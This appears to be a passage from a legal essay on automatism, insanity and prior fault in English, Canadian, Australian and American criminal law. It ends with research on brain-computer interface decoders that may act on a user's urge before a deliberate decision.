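This follows from the English insanity test, the M'Naghten Rules of 1843. The defendant must have had a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" and, because of it, must not have known what he was doing or that it was wrong. Judges have read "disease of the mind" very broadly. In two cases from the 1950s, devoted family men attacked relatives with a hammer. Stanley Charlson hit his ten-year-old son and threw him into a river, possibly because of a brain tumour. His lawyers raised only automatism, and the jury acquitted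 him. Kemp, whose hardened arteries had interrupted the blood supply to his brain, attacked his wife. His lawyers also raised only automatism, but the judge put insanity to the jury. He explained, in a passage that the Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012) quotes, that the law is concerned "not with the brain but with the mind", and that it doesn't matter whether the condition is curable or temporary. The jury found Kemp insane. Denning later agreed with the judge, adding that any mental disorder that has led to violence and is likely to recur is a disease of the mind.

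*Regina v Quick* (1973) supplied the part of the rule that covers external causes. Quick, a diabetic nurse, assaulted a patient and said he had low blood sugar at the time. The trial judge ruled that this amounted to a plea of insanity, so Quick pleaded guilty and appealed. The Court of Appeal held that his prescribed insulin, not his diabetes, had caused whatever went wrong in his mind. Insulin is an external factor, so the jury should have been allowed to consider automatism. Whether he was at fault for drinking and missing meals was a separate question.

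In *R v Sullivan* (1984), a man kicked an elderly friend while recovering from an epileptic seizure. The House of Lords held that the only defence available to him was insanity. Lord Diplock explained that if a disease impairs the faculties of reason, memory and understanding badly enough, it does not matter what caused the disease or how long the impairment lasts. Sullivan had pleaded guilty to assault to avoid a finding of insanity, which at that time meant indefinite detention in hospital.

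*R v Hennessy* (1989) contrasts with Quick's case. Hennessy, also a diabetic, had gone without insulin for days and had dangerously high blood sugar when he drove off in a stolen car. His lawyers argued that stress over his marriage and job was an external cause. The Court of Appeal held that stress and anxiety were too ordinary to count, which left his untreated diabetes, an internal cause. Like Quick, he had pleaded guilty after the judge ruled that his only defence was insanity, and his conviction stood.

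The Supreme Court of Canada had taken a similar view of stress in *R v Rabey* (1980), where a student attacked a classmate he was infatuated with. His psychiatrists compared the shock of rejection to a blow on the head. The court held that the ordinary disappointments of life are not an external cause. Most people who are rejected don't fall into a state of automatism, so when someone does, the cause probably lies in his own make-up. But in 1990 an English judge accepted rape as an external cause, because it could have an appalling effect on any young woman, however well balanced.

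Sleepwalking has produced opposite results in England and Canada. Burgess fell asleep while watching videos with a neighbour, then hit her with a bottle and the video recorder and took her by the throat. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and in 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld the verdict because the cause of his sleepwalking was internal. In Parks's case, the Canadian judges had uncontested evidence that sleepwalking is a sleep disorder and not a mental illness, and thought the chance of another attack infinitesimal. The English court also had evidence that Burgess was unlikely to do it again, but held that a danger of recurrence can be an extra reason to call a condition a disease of the mind, while its absence is no reason not to. If the purpose of the rule is to protect the public, that is an odd way to use evidence about danger.

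### Verdicts and proof

The label changes nearly everything about the trial in England and Wales.

| | External cause (sane automatism) | Internal cause (insanity) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Low blood sugar after taking insulin | High blood sugar after missing insulin |
| Loss of control required | Total | The defendant may have kept some control |
| Who must prove it | Once there is evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant must prove insanity on the balance of probabilities |
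| Verdict in the Crown Court | Not guilty | Not guilty by reason of insanity |
| What the court can then do | Nothing | Discharge him, order supervision for up to two years, or send him to hospital, if necessary with restrictions on release |

A defendant who claims automatism usually needs medical evidence. Denning thought a man's bare assertion that he blacked out was not enough, and he quoted an Australian judge who had called the blackout "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience". If the defendant produces enough evidence, the judge must leave the issue to the jury. The House of Lords confirmed that the prosecution can respond to a plea of automatism by trying to prove that the defendant was insane, so a defendant can't rule out a finding of insanity simply by not raising it.

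The verdict for the same act can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a jury thinks it 40% likely that a diabetic was unconscious when he hit someone. If he had taken insulin, the jury must acquit him, because 40% is far more than a reasonable doubt. If he had missed his insulin, the jury must convict him, because he has failed to show that he was probably insane.

Canada also used to place the burden on the prosecution, until the case of Stone, who killed his wife after she had verbally abused him on a car journey. He said that a "whooshing feeling" came over him and that he next found himself holding a hunting knife. As Glancy and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned in 1999 that the law presumes people act voluntarily, so defendants who say otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Judges are to consider how severe the trigger was, what bystanders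 saw, whether the defendant has a history of such episodes, whether he had another motive, and whether the person who supposedly triggered the attack was also its victim. Tom would do badly on the last two, because he was angry with his brother and his brother was the person hurt.

None of this determines who must pay compensation. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), an English civil case, a lorry driver crashed into a building because a condition he didn't know about had lowered his blood sugar. He had kept some control, so a plea of automatism would probably have failed in a criminal court. The Court of Appeal still held that he had not been negligent, because he had no reason to know that he was unfit to drive. The building's owners lost their claim, and it's hard to see how he was morally to blame either.

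### Criticism and slow reform

Critics of the English rule usually cite the diabetes cases. A diabetic who loses all control after taking insulin as prescribed goes free, while one who loses control after missing a dose through no fault of his own is legally insane. Sleepwalking is also hard to classify, because a person may be prone to it, which is an internal factor, and still need a noise to set it off, which is an external one. Lord Justice Davis told the Law Commission that the distinction between internal and external factors is "illogical, little short of a disgrace and should be abolished". The Commission largely agreed. It also objected to calling people with epilepsy or diabetes insane, a label that may put them off using a defence they are entitled to.

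The rule has a purpose, because a court that acquits a violent sleepwalker outright cannot make him accept treatment. Respondents to the Commission agreed that this was a real gap, although there was no evidence that it often caused trouble. Few people use either defence. Around 30 insanity pleas succeed each year in the Crown Court, and lawyers said they mostly work around the technicalities.

In 2013 the Commission provisionally proposed replacing the insanity verdict with a new one, "not criminally responsible by reason of a recognised medical condition". The condition could be mental or physical, so both diabetics would come under the same rule. The defendant would have to show that he completely lacked one of three capacities: to judge the situation rationally, to understand that the conduct was wrong, or to control his physical acts. Plain automatism would remain a defence in the few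 cases without a medical condition, such as that of the driver attacked by bees.

Nothing came of this for twelve years because the Commission gave priority to the rules on whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. In September 2025 it put the insanity defence back on its programme, calling the case law on the two kinds of automatism "incoherent". The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists insanity among the ten new projects but reports no progress on it. According to the Commission's web page for the project, *The defence of insanity*, work will begin "as soon as resources allow", so Tom's lawyer would be arguing under the old cases for some time yet.

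### Impulses and uncontrolled movements

All of these rules distinguish a person who gives in to an urge from a person whose body moves involuntarily. In *R v Byrne* (1960), a man strangled a young woman, and doctors said that he had violent sexual desires that were difficult or impossible for him to resist. The English appeal court reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter for diminished responsibility, but left his life sentence in place. Nobody treated the strangling as involuntary. Diminished responsibility is a defence only to murder, so someone charged with assault could not use it.

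A more recent English case, *R v McGhee* (2013), involved a man who had mixed a sedative with alcohol and turned violent at a shop. An expert suggested that the combination might have removed his inhibitions. The Court of Appeal answered that "disinhibition is exactly not automatism". He may have been less able to restrain himself, but he still controlled his actions.

American law is somewhat more lenient toward people who can't resist an impulse, but through the insanity defense rather than by treating their acts as involuntary. Under the Model Penal Code's insanity test, a defendant can escape responsibility if a mental disease left him without substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. Congress removed this part of the test from federal law in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. In England, the M'Naghten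 Rules have never covered irresistible impulses. The Law Commission noted that this is a common criticism, but its own proposal would do little to address it, because the loss of control must be a genuine loss of physical control and "not about abnormal desires".

Courts have two decent reasons for being strict. First, nobody can reliably tell whether a man couldn't resist an impulse or simply didn't. Second, people can normally hold back. Bonicalzi and Haggard describe the capacity to inhibit actions as a key feature of human cognition, though damage to the frontal lobe can impair it. When an ordinary adult feels an urge to hit someone and does so, it is fair to assume that he could have stopped, even if he insists that he couldn't.

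Husak's control view fits this rule badly. If a man could not have resisted his urge to strike, he could not have prevented the blow, and it is hard to see why the law should treat him more harshly than a man who had a spasm. Holmes's view fits the rule much better, because the man with the urge did will the contraction of his muscles. English judges talk about control, but on this point they decide cases much as Holmes would have.

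### When something else carries out the urge

A prosecutor would argue that Tom's push was voluntary. He was awake and angry, he had an urge to push his brother, and the push followed. Denning said that "I couldn't help it" is not enough to make an act involuntary. The prosecutor would add that the arm didn't twitch at random, because it made the movement Tom felt like making, against the person he felt like pushing.

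His lawyer would answer that Denning was talking about somebody who "knew what he was doing" and failed to resist. Tom learned what was happening by watching it. On Hart's test, the push formed no part of anything he believed he was doing. Under the Model Penal Code, the question would be whether an urge counts as "effort or determination", and in ordinary English it doesn't. The usual reason for holding people responsible for their impulses doesn't seem to apply either, because the arm moved before Tom had a chance to hold back. In that respect he is like the driver with the bees, but the driver had no wish to hit the pedestrian.

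That exception could sway a jury, but it is not obvious that it should. Suppose the driver had been quarrelling with the pedestrian and, a second before the bees got in, had felt an urge to run him over. If the stings alone made him swerve, the urge was a coincidence and the swerve was still involuntary. In Tom's case, the decoder moved the arm because of his urge, but he played no part in turning that urge into movement.

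Something similar could happen to Mara. Suppose she typed "delete everything of Hartley's" in a draft and was still deciding whether to send it when an agent with access to her screen carried it out. Typing the words was a voluntary act, so her conduct "includes" one, as the Code requires. But she never pressed send, which would have turned the wish into an instruction. A court could hold that typing is enough, and that her liability then depends on her state of mind. It could also hold that only pressing send should count as the act.

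The decided cases don't settle which way a court should rule. In all of them, from Bratty to Byrne, the person who had the urge also carried it out with their own body, so judges never had to decide whether the impulse rule depends on feeling the impulse or on acting on it.

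## Prior fault: when losing control is no excuse

If a court accepted that Tom's push was involuntary, the prosecutor would ask why he had left the arm switched on during a quarrel. People who lose control have often done something beforehand that made it likely, such as drinking, skipping a meal or driving while tired. Courts use this prior fault in two ways.

A court can treat the earlier conduct as the offence, because the person was in control at that point and the conduct caused the harm. The prosecution must then prove that he had the required state of mind at that earlier time. Alternatively, the court can treat the later movement as the offence and stop him from relying on the loss of control. It may then convict him even if he never had the state of mind the offence requires.

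### When the earlier act is the offence

In *Kay v Butterworth* (1945), an English case, a man driving home from a night shift fell asleep and ran into a column of soldiers. The magistrates acquitted him of careless and dangerous driving. The High Court held that they were wrong, because he should have pulled over when he began to feel drowsy. The court needed no special rule to reach this result, because he was already driving carelessly before he fell asleep. He could be guilty even if he hadn't foreseen a crash, as long as a careful driver would have stopped.

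Emil Decina had a seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car mounted the pavement and killed four girls. He was driving alone, and he knew that he had epilepsy and that a seizure could come without warning. In *People v. Decina* (1956), the state's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with causing death by reckless or culpably negligent driving, reasoning that he made his choice when he set out, knowing what might happen. A dissenting judge asked how anyone could drive recklessly while unconscious. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard a doctor's evidence that should have stayed confidential.

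Paul Robinson, an American law professor, collected many such cases. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), he describes Gooze, a New Jersey driver with a history of blackouts from Ménière's syndrome, a disorder of the inner ear. Gooze blacked out and ran over a pedestrian. The court reasoned that nobody is liable for what he does while asleep, but a driver "is responsible for allowing himself to go to sleep".

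Driving cases are fairly easy because driving goes on for a long time, whereas firing a gun takes an instant. In the Australian case *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), a young man robbed a service station with a sawn-off rifle that was loaded and cocked, with the safety catch off. The attendant moved suddenly while Ryan was trying to tie him up, and Ryan said that he stepped back in surprise and pulled the trigger by reflex. The attendant died, and a New South Wales jury convicted Ryan of murder. Because the death happened during an armed robbery, the prosecution didn't have to prove that he meant to kill, but it still had to prove that a voluntary act caused the death. Judges in the state still tell juries that the prosecution must prove the act was voluntary, according to a suggested direction in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Automatism*.

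The High Court of Australia upheld the conviction, but its judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice Barwick accepted that a jury might find the squeeze of the trigger involuntary, but thought it could still convict by treating Ryan's pointing of a cocked and loaded gun as the act that killed the man. Justice Windeyer thought the squeeze itself was voluntary. He reasoned that Ryan had his finger on the trigger so that he could fire if he needed to, and that a quick response by an alert mind differs from a spasm.

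### Drink, drugs and two kinds of intent

Robert Lipman took LSD with a young woman in London. He said he believed he was at the centre of the earth, fighting snakes. When he came round, she was dead, with a sheet crammed into her mouth. The jury acquitted him of murder but convicted him of manslaughter, and in 1969 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. He had no idea he was attacking a person, but he had chosen to take the drug.

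The House of Lords confirmed the general rule in *DPP v Majewski* (1976). Majewski took barbiturates and amphetamines with alcohol, then attacked people in a pub and the police who came to arrest him. He said he remembered nothing. The law lords held that he could not use his intoxication as a defence to assault, because assault is a crime of basic intent.

An offence is, roughly, one of basic intent if recklessness is enough for guilt, as it is for assault, unlawful wounding and criminal damage. Manslaughter is also a basic-intent offence. An offence is one of specific intent if the prosecution must prove a particular intention, as it must for murder, theft, and wounding with intent to cause serious harm. Lawyers disagree about exactly where the line falls. If a defendant was too drunk to form a specific intent, the jury must acquit him of the offence that requires it, but it can usually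 convict him of a basic-intent offence instead. This is why Lipman was guilty of manslaughter and not murder. Theft has no basic-intent alternative, so a man drunk enough to think someone else's bag was his own could go free.

According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 chapter summary*, which accompanies a criminal law textbook, in basic-intent cases the defendant's fault in voluntarily taking a dangerous intoxicant substitutes for the guilty mind he lacked when he attacked someone. The prosecution doesn't have to show that he ever thought he might become violent.

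American law mostly follows a similar pattern. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who was too drunk to notice a risk counts as reckless if he would have noticed it sober. Robinson points out that intoxication counts as self-induced under the Code even if the person only should have known that the substance could intoxicate him. His example is a man who accepts what he believes is an ordinary cigarette from a neighbour, though he should have been suspicious because it was hand-rolled. If he then drives too fast and kills someone because the drug kept him from seeing the danger, he could be guilty of reckless homicide under the Code. Hawaii rejected this part of the Code because it equates getting drunk with disregarding the risks of whatever one does later. Montana, by contrast, barred juries from considering voluntary intoxication when deciding whether a defendant had the required state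 of mind. Glancy and colleagues recount that a double homicide defendant called Egelhoff challenged that law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1996.

The argument for these rules is that everyone knows drink and certain drugs can make people violent, so anyone who takes them accepts the danger. That is true of some drinkers some of the time, but most people who get drunk hurt nobody and have no reason to expect that they will hurt anyone. The rules still apply if one of them does.

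### Insulin and Valium

Courts found it harder to say that a diabetic who misses lunch has accepted the danger of hitting someone. In *Regina v Quick*, the case of the diabetic nurse, the judges suggested that automatism would not excuse a person who could reasonably have foreseen the loss of control, for example from drinking against medical advice or skipping meals while on insulin. This is a negligence test, so Quick could have failed it without realising that he might become dangerous. The judges quashed his conviction because no jury had considered the question.

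Ten years later, the Court of Appeal required more. John Bailey, also a diabetic, went to see the man his former partner was now living with, and they had tea and talked. As e-lawresources' *R v Bailey* recounts, he said he felt unwell and asked for sugar and water, and about ten minutes later he pretended to have lost a glove. When the other man bent down to look for it, Bailey hit him with an iron bar, leaving a wound that needed ten stitches. Bailey said he had taken insulin without eating and wasn't conscious of what he did. The trial judge told the jury that Bailey couldn't rely on automatism he had brought on himself.

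The Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake. For a basic-intent offence such as unlawful wounding, the prosecution had to prove recklessness. Lord Justice Griffiths said a jury could find recklessness if the accused knew that something he did, or failed to do, was likely to make him "aggressive, unpredictable or uncontrolled" and so might lead him to injure someone. The court doubted that even diabetics generally know that failing to eat after taking insulin can have this effect. For wounding with intent, a specific-intent offence, automatism could in principle be a defence even if Bailey had been reckless.

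His legal argument was good, but the blackout almost certainly never happened. He had brought the iron bar with him and told the police that he wanted to teach the man a lesson, and a doctor thought it very unlikely that he would lose awareness a few minutes after taking sugar. The court upheld the conviction.

*R v Hardie* (1984) extended this more generous approach to some drugs. Paul Hardie's partner had asked him to leave their flat. He took several of her old Valium tablets to calm himself, believing they would do him no harm, and later set fire to a wardrobe while she and her daughter were in the next room. The trial judge treated the Valium like alcohol or LSD. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because people take Valium as a sedative and don't generally expect it to make them aggressive. It held that the jury should have considered whether taking the Valium was reckless.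 Morally, too, it is hard to blame Hardie for much more than taking someone else's pills, unless he had some warning of how he might react.

These rules don't apply to a diabetic who has missed his insulin. He has to plead insanity, and Jahangir, Child and Crombag note in *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences* that English law has no prior fault rule for that defence. A diabetic who recklessly skips his insulin can therefore get the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, even though he could go to prison if he had recklessly skipped dinner instead.

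### Coley and its critics

In *R v Coley* (2013), a young man who had smoked a great deal of cannabis had a brief psychotic episode and attacked his neighbour with a knife. The jury convicted him of attempted murder, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that he could not rely on automatism as a defence. *Automatism* (Kopelman, 2022) quotes the court's requirement that a defendant's movements be "wholly involuntary". Coley had dressed for the intrusion, armed himself, found the keys and let himself in, so he was still deciding what to do, even though delusions may have led him to do it.

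*Coley* has also come to be treated as authority for a broader rule. According to guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, automatism is not available to anyone who brought on "an acute state of involuntary behaviour" by voluntarily taking intoxicants. This version of the rule requires no foresight and makes no exception for a sedative like Hardie's. *Coley* is weak support for it, because the Court of Appeal had already decided that Coley was in control of his movements. The court also warned at the start of its judgment, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *R v Coley* (2013), that the three appeals it was deciding depended on their own facts and were not an occasion for a general statement of the law on insanity or loss of capacity.

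The English criminal lawyer J. J. Child, writing with Reed in *Automatism is never a defence* (2014), has a more basic objection to rules of this kind. They argue that "automatism" is only shorthand for saying that the defendant did not act voluntarily. Since voluntary conduct is part of every offence, a court that bars the plea is convicting the defendant without one of the elements of the crime, and using his earlier fault as a substitute, rather than denying him an excuse. That would be fair only if the earlier fault were about as bad as what is missing, and Child and Reed conclude that it isn't, even for basic-intent offences.

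This counts against the broader rule, but it doesn't show that the court reached the wrong result for Coley, who chose to pick up the knife. Suppose a man smokes cannabis, collapses in a fit he had no reason to expect, and breaks someone's nose with his elbow. Under the strict bar, he could get the same assault conviction as a man who threw a punch. A judge can give him a lighter sentence, but he will still have an assault on his record. Child and Reed discuss a separate automatism offence that would describe what such people did wrong. They argue that if a legislature didn't think this conduct deserved its own offence, it should stop courts from using that conduct to convict people of other offences.

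### Canada changes its mind

Canada has tried a strict bar twice and is now trying negligence. In the 1970s, its Supreme Court adopted much the same rule as *Majewski*. Henri Daviault later challenged his conviction under that rule. He had drunk about eight beers and most of a large bottle of brandy when he sexually assaulted a 65-year-old woman who used a wheelchair. A pharmacologist said that someone who had drunk that much might lose contact with reality. In 1994, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that an intention to get drunk can't replace the intention to commit an assault, and that a person so drunk that he was like an automaton must, in rare cases, have a defence.

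The public was furious, and in 1995 Parliament added section 33.1 to the Criminal Code. The section removed the defence for violent offences if the intoxication was self-induced. It treated everyone who became violent in that state as having fallen far below the standard of reasonable care, regardless of what they had taken or could have expected.

Glancy and colleagues describe two Ontario defendants whose cases show how much this could cover. Thomas Chan, 19, ate magic mushrooms with friends, having found similar drugs mild and pleasant before. He began calling his mother and sister Satan, ran to his father's house and stabbed him to death. David Sullivan tried to kill himself by taking 30 to 80 tablets of a drug prescribed to help him stop smoking. He came to believe that his mother was an alien and stabbed her, but she survived. The Ontario Court of Appeal held in 2020 that section 33.1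 was unconstitutional. Getting intoxicated, perhaps only mildly, isn't necessarily a marked departure from what a reasonable person would do.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in *R v Brown* (2022). Matthew Brown had drunk alcohol and eaten magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary. He lost touch with reality, broke into a stranger's house and attacked her with a broom handle, permanently injuring her hands. The court unanimously restored his acquittal because the section allowed a conviction without proof that he could have foreseen either losing control or hurting anyone. It added that Parliament could pass a narrower law to protect victims, such as a separate offence of dangerous intoxication or a rule based on criminal negligence.

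Parliament amended section 33.1 within six weeks and adopted a negligence standard. A person who harms someone while extremely intoxicated is now guilty of the violent offence if, before reaching that state, they took markedly less care than a reasonable person would have over what they consumed. The court must consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that the substance might cause extreme intoxication and lead the user to harm someone. It must also consider anything the accused did to avoid that risk. Under this test, Chan's earlier experience with mushrooms would matter a good deal, and so would having a sober friend in the house.

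The amended section assesses fault at the right moment, but it still makes a careless drug user guilty of assault or manslaughter, as if he had acted voluntarily. Child and Reed's objection about labels therefore still applies.

The table sets out what each case or rule requires.

| Standard | Case or rule | What the accused must have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bar | *Coley*, as prosecutors in England and Wales read it | Nothing, if he chose to take the intoxicant |
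| Strict bar | *Lipman* and *Majewski* (England and Wales), for basic-intent offences | Nothing, if he voluntarily took a dangerous intoxicant |
| Strict as to the death | *Ryan* (New South Wales) | Not the death, because it happened during an armed robbery |
| Recklessness | *Bailey* (England and Wales) | That he was likely to become aggressive, unpredictable or uncontrolled, and might hurt someone |
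| Recklessness | *Hardie* (England and Wales) | That the drug might make him aggressive or dangerous |
| Recklessness or gross negligence | *Decina* (New York) | He knew that a seizure could strike while he was driving, and the court relied on that |
| Negligence | Section 33.1 as amended in 2022 (Canada) | Nothing, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk and he fell far below the expected care |
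| Negligence | *Quick* (England and Wales) | Nothing, if he could reasonably have foreseen losing control |
| Negligence | *Kay v Butterworth* (England and Wales) | Nothing, if a careful driver would have stopped |

England and Wales appear under all three standards, and which one applies depends mainly on what the accused swallowed and whether he was driving.

### The same question in a civil court

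The court in *Mansfield v Weetabix* found the lorry driver not negligent because it compared him with a reasonably competent driver who didn't know he had a condition that could impair his driving. The claimants could point out that the police had stopped him for a driving offence earlier the same day. But he didn't know he had a tumour, and low blood sugar can itself prevent a person from noticing that something is wrong.

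In an older case, *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a driver had a stroke shortly before he set out, felt strange, hit a van and kept going until he hit a parked car. The High Court did hold him liable, both because he had kept some control and because he went on driving when he should have realised he was unfit. In *Mansfield*, the Court of Appeal accepted only the second reason. In both cases, liability depended on whether the driver had a warning he should have acted on.

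### Matching the offence to the earlier state of mind

Robinson thinks most of these rules apply the wrong test. If the accused was at fault for losing control, or for getting into the situation that gave him a defence, they hold him responsible for whatever followed. In one of Robinson's examples, a camper's faulty exhaust starts a forest fire, and the camper burns a field as a firebreak to save a nearby town. Some American laws would deny him a defence to arson if he was at fault in causing the emergency. But he might have been careless about the exhaust without having any reason to think it would start a fire, let alone one that would force him to burn a farmer's crops.

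Under Robinson's alternative, the court first lets the accused keep his defence for what he did later, because he really was unconscious or needed to save the town. It then asks what his state of mind was at the earlier time about the harm that eventually happened. If he intended it, he is guilty of the intentional offence. If he saw the risk and took it, he is guilty of the reckless offence. If he should have seen the risk but didn't, he is guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence.

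Suppose a man with epilepsy doesn't take his medicine, has a seizure in a lift and hits two people. Robinson would convict him of intentional assault if he skipped the medicine in order to hurt them, and of reckless assault if he knew that missing a dose might lead to someone getting hurt. The answer depends on what he intended or foresaw when he skipped the medicine, not only on whether he was at fault for skipping it.

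The proposal can make the law harsher as well as milder. Robinson imagines a man who knows that he beats his wife uncontrollably whenever he comes home drunk. He decides to kill her and drinks heavily so that he will do it. By the time he kills her, he is too drunk to know what he is doing. Another man goes drinking with no idea that he might hurt his wife, and kills her. Under the Model Penal Code, both men would be guilty of manslaughter. Robinson would convict the first of murder, because he intended his wife's death when he started drinking, and the second of negligent homicide at most.

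The philosopher of law Larry Alexander (2021) argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* that we should judge a person separately at each time he acts. He can be blameless when he causes the harm and still have been to blame when he set it up. Alexander finds this so obviously right that he sees no puzzle left to solve.

Courts have mostly not followed this advice. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the criminal law's main approach is to deny a defence to anyone who contrived it, while most theorists would allow the defence and punish the person for contriving it. Jahangir and colleagues side with the courts about true defences such as self-defence. In their example, a woman who wants to kill a man hands him a knife, taunts him until he lashes out, and then shoots him. Robinson would say the shooting was justified but she is guilty of murder for the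 taunting. Jahangir and colleagues find it incoherent to call the same killing both justified and criminal. They add that the man's own decision to attack would normally break the chain of causation between the taunts and his death.

Neither objection does much to weaken Robinson's model in cases of automatism. Nobody thinks Decina's swerve was justified, and a seizure isn't a free choice that could break a causal chain. Jahangir and colleagues accept that something like Robinson's model is the best approach to automatism and intoxication.

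In these cases, the weaknesses of Robinson's proposal are practical. He admits that it would be complicated to write into statutes and hard to prove in court, since a jury would have to work out what someone was thinking hours before the harm, often before he was drunk. Some injuries would also not be crimes, because England has no general offence of injuring someone by negligence. A defendant who carelessly failed to foresee that a drug would make him violent might be guilty of nothing. That may be right for a single bad reaction, but it is harder to defend when someone repeatedly gets into fights while intoxicated and has never bothered to ask why.

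### Choosing the time frame

A more sceptical objection is that courts look back only when they want to convict. The American legal scholar Mark Kelman argued in 1981 that judges sometimes look only at the moment of the harm and sometimes include the events leading up to it, with no principle for choosing between the two. If he is right, requiring judges to consider earlier events just gives them another way to reach the result they already prefer.

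Two Kentucky cases that Robinson discusses support this. In 1879, the state's highest court considered the case of a man called Fain, who had gone to sleep with a gun in the public room of a hotel and killed someone when he was woken. He said he had a disorder that made him violent if roused. The judges thought that he had been reckless to fall asleep there armed and deserved some punishment, but that no law allowed them to punish him. Going to sleep with a gun "did no injury to any one", and he was unconscious when he fired. In 1954, the court considered the case of a driver called Smith, who knew he had frequent blackouts and killed a pedestrian during one. It refused to let him argue that he had not acted voluntarily. The court cited Fain's case without explaining how the two differed, even though getting into the car had done no injury to anyone either.

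A sceptic can also cite *Ryan*. Barwick focused on the earlier pointing of the gun and Windeyer on the squeeze of the trigger, yet both upheld the conviction.

Judges need some limit on how far back they can look. Child (2014), in *Prior fault*, observes that courts don't ask whether a defendant had a guilty mind "at some non-specific point in D's life". If they did, a prosecutor could find fault in almost anyone's past. Robinson's approach supplies part of the limit. It requires the prosecution to identify a particular act, prove that it caused the harm, and prove what the accused thought about that harm when he did it. On this test, Fain would have been guilty of reckless homicide if he knew how he behaved when woken, and Smith's case would have come out the same way.

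It doesn't remove the choice altogether. A court could judge Bailey by his decision not to eat, when he may not have thought about violence, or by his decision to carry an iron bar to another man's house, when he plainly had. A prosecutor will naturally pick the second. I see nothing unfair in that, provided the court applies the same test to whichever act the prosecutor picks and is equally willing to consider earlier events that help the accused. The English court that upheld Larsonneur's conviction didn't meet the second condition, because it disregarded the fact that police had brought her into the country.

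### Four questions to ask about any case

The cases and criticisms suggest four questions that could help a prosecutor, a claimant's lawyer or a friend deciding whom to blame. Each will weigh the answers differently.

1. **What did the person do earlier, while still in control?** It has to be something specific, such as setting out in a car, taking a drug or cocking a gun. For Mara, it might be giving an agent access to the shared server. A person whose drink somebody else has spiked may have done nothing relevant at all.

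2. **What risk did the person know about?** A Scottish driver who drove while sleepwalking had no defence, because he had sleepwalked after drinking before and had been drinking that night. The lorry driver in *Mansfield* had never heard of his condition. Where the law requires only negligence, the question becomes what the person should have known. *Dangerous and Delusional* covers both versions when it describes prior fault as voluntary conduct that causes a delusion which "would or should have been foreseeable".

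3. **What precaution was available?** Ryan could have left the safety catch on, and Decina could have taken a bus. English courts have not always pressed this point. In 2006, a judge directed the acquittal of a diabetic woman charged with causing death by dangerous driving, on the ground that she was not at fault. She had had three previous episodes of low blood sugar without warning. Her doctors had recommended that she check her glucose before driving, and she had not done so.

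4. **Did the harm fall within the risk?** If one of Decina's tyres had burst and sent him onto the pavement, he would still have been wrong to drive, but the danger that made it wrong would not have killed anyone. Similarly, if Tom knew only that his arm sometimes dropped cups, he had a reason to keep it away from the good china. He had no warning that it might act on an urge to push his brother.

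## Brain signals that move a device before the user decides

Whether Tom's arm can act on an urge depends mainly on where the electrodes sit in his brain and how much evidence the decoder needs before it moves the arm.

### From electrodes to movement

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, worked with a 27-year-old man who had been unable to move his hands since a spinal injury eight years earlier. His BCI closes his own hand in four steps:

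1. A chip about four millimetres square, with 96 electrodes, sits in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. It samples the brain's electrical activity 30,000 times a second.
2. Software reduces each tenth of a second of recording to 96 numbers, one for the strength of the signal at each electrode.
3. At the start of each session, the man spends about ten minutes imagining that he is opening or closing his hand, copying an animated hand on a screen. From these examples, the decoder learns which patterns go with each movement and which go with rest.
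4. The decoder then scores each new pattern from −1 (rest) to 1 (movement). When the score for closing the hand rises above zero, the threshold, a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulates the muscles and the hand closes.

The hand closed 89.2% of the times the researchers asked the man to close it, and never opened by mistake. It also sometimes closed when nobody had asked. To estimate how often, the researchers checked randomly shifted stretches of the recordings and found a closing in 8.1% of them. They couldn't tell whether the man had wanted to close his hand then, and a court couldn't tell from the same data either.

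A designer can make the device act earlier by lowering the threshold, but more noise will then register as commands. When the man meant to close his hand, the score rose gradually. By 1,100 milliseconds before the movement, it already differed from the score on trials without intention. In one analysis, the researchers applied a lower threshold to the same score, and the score crossed it about 70 milliseconds before the hand moved.

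Where an implant sits in the brain can also affect how early it responds. Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues explain in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (2012) that a decoder can use low-level signals about a movement's direction and speed, or higher-level signals about its goal. The posterior parietal cortex carries more of the higher-level signals. For *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions* (2026), Bougou, Gamez and colleagues recorded from this region and the motor cortex in two paralysed people who were asked to intend hand movements. Parietal neurons typically responded 1.2 seconds into the trial and motor cortex neurons 1.9 seconds into it, so a parietal decoder could respond more than half a second earlier than one in the motor cortex.

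A parietal decoder could also pick up things that aren't the user's plans. When one participant simply watched a video of hand actions, Bougou and colleagues identified the action from his parietal cortex activity with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. A decoder like this controlling Tom's arm might have to distinguish his own plan to push from the sight of his brother pushing.

### The piano that seemed to play itself

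Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) describes Nancy Smith, who enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology later connected an implant in her posterior parietal cortex to a virtual keyboard, and she played simple tunes by imagining the finger movements. She told them that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it".

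To find out why, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded single neurons in Smith and a second paralysed participant for *Implicit mechanisms of intention*. On each trial, a cue told the participant either to shrug a shoulder, which both could still do, or to try to squeeze a hand, which neither could. The participant watched a dial sweep round a clock, waited for at least one full turn, and then moved, or tried to, when they felt the urge. Afterwards, they reported where the dial had been when the urge came.

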